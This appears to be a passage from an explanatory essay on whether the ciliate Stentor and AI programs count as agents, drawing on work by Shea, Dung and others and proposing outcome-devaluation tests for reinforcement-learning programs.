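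If someone faces only one bet on one drawer, her choice reveals very little, because she might know the odds or might always pick the first prize. Similarly, Stentor has only a handful of responses, and nobody can set it new goals and see whether it pursues them well, so the theorem can't be used to show that it has a world model. The cell might have one anyway, but it doesn't need one to escape, since the escape sequence could be produced by rules alone.

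*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that observe only part of their situation and to worlds that involve chance. The extended claim still covers only general agents, so it does not apply to Stentor, which observes very little of its pond but is not general.

### Goals that have to fit together

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues that a system that represents goals is an agent only if those goals are also reasonably coherent. He reserves the term "goal-directedness" for accounts based on real internal representations and uses "outcome-directedness" for accounts based only on behaviour.

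The behavioural accounts already require coherence. If a robot drove halfway to its charger, turned back to deliver a parcel, then turned round again and never finished either task, we would have trouble finding any goal that predicted its movements. But the robot might still contain good representations of both goals and an excellent method for working out how to reach each one. An account based on representations would have to count it as an agent unless the account also required coherence.

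In *Representation and Agency*, a summary published in April 2026, Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants food but also their friends' respect. They need to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, or they will keep undoing with one action what they achieved with another. Shea recognises that people are often incoherent, so he treats coherence as a matter of degree. He also argues that the need for coherence grows as a system becomes better at pursuing goals, because the system then has more ways to work against itself.

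If irritation always takes priority over feeding, Stentor can't waver between them, so it behaves coherently without needing a mechanism to weigh one against the other. Coherent behaviour is therefore poor evidence of agency in such a simple organism. If the cell did trade food against danger, an experimenter could check whether it did so at a consistent rate. This would take many trials, because a cell that chose at random with stable odds would sometimes look inconsistent.

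### Degrees and kinds of artificial agency

Other philosophers also doubt that a single test can settle whether something is an agent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency, so a system can be more of an agent in one respect and less in another. The table uses these dimensions to compare Stentor (author's application) with a program that learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning.

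| Dimension | Stentor | Game-playing program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal, like all living things | Minimal; higher if it calculates the expected value of each action |
| Autonomy: acting without outside prompting, and learning | Starts its own behaviour, but learns little | Acts without prompting and learns |
| Efficacy: affecting the world directly | Changes the water around it | Low, since it acts only in a virtual world |
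| Planning | No evidence | Minimal, since it learns actions that pay off later |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons | No evidence | Would require beliefs and the ability to reflect on reasons |

Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria meet this criterion. The more demanding form of goal-directedness matches the distinction between goal-directed action and habit in the rat experiments. Dung draws less of a contrast between Stentor-like organisms and chess programs than one might expect, because both have goals in the minimal sense. A language model that only answers prompts has less autonomy and efficacy than a bacterium, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text. If it can also run programs or control a machine, its efficacy increases, although its internal workings may be the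 same.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes an agent as a system to which some things are "up", and characterises its autonomy by the changing set of factors that restrict what is up to it. The paper also discusses Steward, a philosopher who holds that most animals have agency and that agency is impossible if everything is determined in advance. Even on this view, chance in the way Stentor lets go does not show that it is an agent, because a loaded die also behaves unpredictably and nothing is up to the die.

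### What carries over from Stentor

The most useful lesson from Stentor is that we often can't tell from behaviour alone what process produces it. A program that plays a game well may calculate what each move will lead to, or it may rely on a very large set of learned responses. Watching it play the same game for longer won't necessarily show which it does.

Changing the value of the outcome is a better test, in machines as in rats. Suppose a program has learned that red keys open boxes of coins, blue keys open boxes of gems, and both coins and gems add to its score. The programmers then make coins worthless and let the program learn this from loose coins, with no keys present. If it chooses actions by their expected outcomes, it should ignore the next red key it sees but still collect blue ones. If it has only learned that picking up red keys raises its score, it should keep collecting them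 until it has opened a few boxes without scoring (author's example).

Some practical obstacles to testing Stentor don't arise with a computer program. Researchers can save the program's exact state and restart it from there a thousand times, with new random numbers each time, to see how much its choices vary. With Stentor, they would have to wait for the same cell to settle again after every trial.

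Researchers can also read every number inside an artificial network, whereas nobody has identified the molecules that store Stentor's state during escape. They can change any of these numbers and see what happens, although they may not understand what the numbers mean, as AlphaGo's long list shows. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to the internal activity of networks, so that it no longer relies only on behaviour.

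Other conclusions don't carry over. Unlike a program, Stentor has to feed and repair itself to go on existing. A chess program stays intact on its disk even if it loses every game. Someone who bases agency on self-maintenance could accept Stentor as an agent and reject a chess program that plans 20 moves ahead, while someone who bases it on choosing by expected outcome could do the opposite.

Natural selection shaped Stentor's responses through survival and reproduction, while engineers choose what to reward when they train a program. It is therefore easier to find out what training favoured in a program than what selection favoured in Stentor, though the program may have learned something else that happened to earn the same reward. Engineers can check by changing the reward and training the program again from the beginning, which nobody can do with Stentor's ancestors.
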